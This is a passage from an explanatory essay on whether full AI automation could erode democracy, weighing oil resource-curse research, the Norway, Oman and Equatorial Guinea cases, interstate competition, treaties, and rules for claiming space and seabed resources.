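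Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful for as long as possible. They take encouragement from the history of metalworking. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread with it. Drago and Laine want AI to develop more like iron, and propose several ways to encourage this:

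- Developers would build tools that make workers more productive, instead of agents that replace them.
- Small firms and individuals would run their own AI models, trained on local knowledge that they kept to themselves.
- Later, each person would have an agent that earned an income by applying that person's taste and judgement.
- The law would forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards.
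- Governments would pay for defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks, because a catastrophe would give them an excuse to centralise power.

Drago and Laine accept that people will not stay competitive forever. They hope the extra time would let more people acquire a share of the AI economy and let governments prepare. Trammell and Patel say that trying to keep human work essential permanently is hopeless. The two positions are compatible, because if governments needed workers for a few more years, voters could use that time to pass laws about who controls robots. But the plan for personal agents has a physical weakness, because agents run on chips and electricity, and someone who owns neither can lose their agent when the supplier raises the price or cuts the connection.

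Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. Randomly chosen members would have less expertise than career politicians, but AI could supply much of what they lack. A small elite would find it harder to recruit them in advance. Choosing members by lot could improve the laws on land and energy, but a parliament with such members would depend as much as any other on its laws being obeyed.

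### What oil did to democracy

Oil offers the best available test of whether governments become less democratic when they have a source of income other than their citizens. In an influential early study, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to estimate how a state's reliance on oil related to its democracy score five years later, after allowing for income, earlier scores and other differences between countries. He measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by total economic output.

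States that relied more on oil were less democratic, and the pattern held outside the Middle East. A state as reliant on oil as Nigeria would score about 1.5 points lower on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not, perhaps because farming employs more people and its income goes mostly to private owners.

Ross tested three explanations. Oil-rich governments may keep taxes low and hand out favours so that people demand less from them. They may spend their oil money on police and soldiers, or growth from oil may not bring the education and new kinds of work that tend to produce democracy. He found some support for all three. The first is the closest to the intelligence curse, but Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand democracy.

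In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole finding, objecting that comparisons between countries can confuse cause and effect. Two countries might each export $10 billion of oil a year. One has an economy of $200 billion, so its reliance on oil is 5 per cent. The other has an economy of only $20 billion because a dictator ruined every other industry, so its reliance is 50 per cent. Oil will seem to have caused the dictatorship in the second country even if the dictatorship came first.

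Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with themselves over time, using records from as early as 1800 up to 2006. They also checked whether oil and mineral producers had become less democratic relative to neighbours without such resources. Increases in resource reliance were not associated with dictatorship, and in many of their tests countries became more democratic as their resource income grew.

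Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) by reanalysing Haber and Menaldo's data without assuming that oil had affected politics the same way for 200 years. They found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that since about 1980 oil wealth had made dictatorships markedly less likely to become democracies. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when many governments in developing countries took over their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves.

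Researchers still dispute whether oil income hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several measures of democracy and several statistical methods and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person.

Andersen and Ross's explanation fits the argument about AI better than a simple rule that resources harm democracy, because it implies that the danger depends on who receives the income. Owners of private companies might be a greater threat to democracy than the government if they kept most of the profits from AI, but a government that took half of every AI company would have more money that did not depend on voters' work.

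Two large gaps limit the research as a guide to full automation. Andersen and Ross studied whether dictatorships became democracies, not whether established democracies collapse. Even the richest petrostate also needs people as soldiers, police officers and engineers. These studies included no government that could do without such people, so a weak effect of oil on democracy would not be very reassuring.

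### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway had the sixteenth-highest reliance on oil in Ross's data, just above Iran, and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, more than 60 years before it found large amounts of oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, adds that Norway already had a capable civil service with little corruption, a sound legal system and news media that examined how the government worked. Voters could therefore decide how to use the money before any ruler could take control of it.

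Norway seems to fit a pattern. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies. But the Norwegian government gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still drafts young people into its army. Norway has shown that good institutions can manage a large windfall, but its government has always needed its people.

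Some dictatorships that found oil treated their citizens better than others did. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, according to research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that Drago and Laine describe. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil wealth.

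Eibl and Hertog attribute much of this difference to fear. Rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did, built welfare states to prevent one. Drago and Laine doubt that fear would have this effect under full automation, because a government with good surveillance and armed drones would have less reason to fear a revolt. Omanis gained hospitals but not the power to remove the sultan, so they still had no democratic control over how the country used its oil.

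### Competition between states

Even a democracy that wanted to automate slowly might feel unable to. Binder argues that if the United States gave up automated factories, China would gain a far larger industrial base. If both agreed to stop, they would still have to restrain every other country, and Binder writes that the rewards of automating would be so large that "someone would say yes."

Military power adds to the pressure. An automated country would need few workers to make weapons and few soldiers to use them, so a small population would no longer be a weakness. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rival would produce four times as much.

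Sharing output with citizens would also put a democracy at a military disadvantage, because its industry would grow more slowly. For example, a democracy and a dictatorship might start with equal industries. The dictatorship reinvests everything and doubles its capacity every 12 months, while the democracy gives half of its output to its people and doubles every 20 months, as in Binder's estimate. After five years, the dictatorship would have 32 times its original capacity and the democracy 8 times. The democracy's government might then tell voters who wanted hospitals and unspoiled valleys that defense had to come first.

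These figures assume that the fastest grower wins, which is not always true. Four such democracies acting together would match the dictatorship's capacity. A country whose nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack might also deter a much richer enemy, as nuclear weapons protect poor countries today. Slower growth would also weaken the pressure. With a doubling time of four years, a two-year head start would give a country about 1.4 times its rival's production instead of four times.

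### Treaties and shared supply chains

Countries have sometimes resisted this kind of temptation. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine do. Treaties, inspections and security guarantees probably helped. But a ban on automated factories would be harder to maintain, because a factory could make its owner rich, while a nuclear weapon costs money and earns none.

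The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, comes closer to dealing with that problem. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, so a country could not profit simply by staying out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But industry also developed affordable substitutes for the chemicals, and nothing comparable could replace a fully automated economy.

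A treaty could regulate automation without banning it. Countries could agree on a maximum growth rate for robot production, or a minimum share of output for their citizens, so that none of them fell behind the others by being generous to its people. Violations would be fairly easy to detect at first, because factories and power stations are large and visible to satellites. Cheating would also take time. If a country secretly automated 1 per cent of its industry and that part doubled every year, it would need between six and seven years to reach the original size of the whole industry. The most difficult period would come later, when every country had a large automated sector and a violation could change the balance of power within months.

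Supply chains could help enforce such an agreement. For years the Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has blocked their sale to China since 2019. If each country in a group made an essential part, the others could refuse to supply any member that broke the rules. The countries would then depend on one another much as rulers have depended on their workers.

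This leverage would probably be temporary, since rivals have a strong reason to learn to make the parts themselves. Binder notes that a mature automated sector would need nothing from the rest of the economy, and many countries have enough raw materials to support one. Governments also control the power to cut off supplies, and could use it to weaken competitors instead of protecting anyone's voters. Members could make free elections a condition of supply. The European Union requires countries to be democracies before they join, but has found it much harder to act against members whose governments later weaken democracy.

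### First claims on unowned resources

Trammell and Patel expect some factories to operate in outer space and international waters, where no government that citizens could vote out controls the resources. The rules there are incomplete, and the first countries and companies to arrive could greatly influence those rules.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon or elsewhere in space, but it does not clearly settle who owns extracted minerals. A US law of 2015 lets American citizens keep and sell the space resources they obtain, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. The Moon Agreement of 1979 treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, but no country that launches its own astronauts has joined it.

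A rule that gives everyone a share of a resource is fragile if a powerful country can take the resource without following the rule. International law, for example, treats the minerals of the deep seabed as a common heritage, and an international authority issues permits to explore for them. But the United States never joined this arrangement, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for seabed mining in international waters.

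If resources go to whoever claims them first, machines that build more machines would make ownership very unequal. Suppose two companies send self-copying mining robots to a group of asteroids, and both fleets double every year and claim asteroids in proportion to their size. A company that starts one year earlier than its rival will end up with about two-thirds of the asteroids, and one that starts three years earlier will end up with almost nine-tenths. People born later, or in countries without a space programme, would get nothing unless the rules gave them a share.

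Such a rule would be hard to change. The owners would have spent money in reliance on it, and courts often protect people who have done so, such as American developers who already hold permits. The owners would also be richer and better able to defend their claims. Any new treaty would need the consent of the countries that had gained most from the old one.

Countries that come late to a resource have occasionally won a change in the rules for sharing it. Satellites in geostationary orbit stay above one point on the equator, and for a long time countries got the best positions mainly by applying first. Developing countries objected that nothing would be left for them. In 1988 governments agreed to reserve every country at least one position for use in certain radio bands. Existing satellites kept their places, and the reform succeeded partly because there were still enough positions to share.

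Early rules can also favour citizens. Norway declared in 1963 that the resources under its continental shelf belonged to the state, six years before drillers made the first big discovery there. When Alaska became a state in 1959, it had to keep ownership of the minerals under its public land, though it could lease them to companies. Both decisions were easy to make because few people yet had a fortune at stake, and both left later voters with publicly owned resources to control.

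Governments could apply the same principle to asteroids and the seabed by granting leases of perhaps 20 years instead of permanent ownership. Each generation could then raise the rent, change other terms or leave a site alone. On Earth, a state can send officials to remove a tenant who refuses to go. Removing a fleet of mining robots from an asteroid would take machines at least as capable as the tenant's, commanded by someone who still answered to voters.
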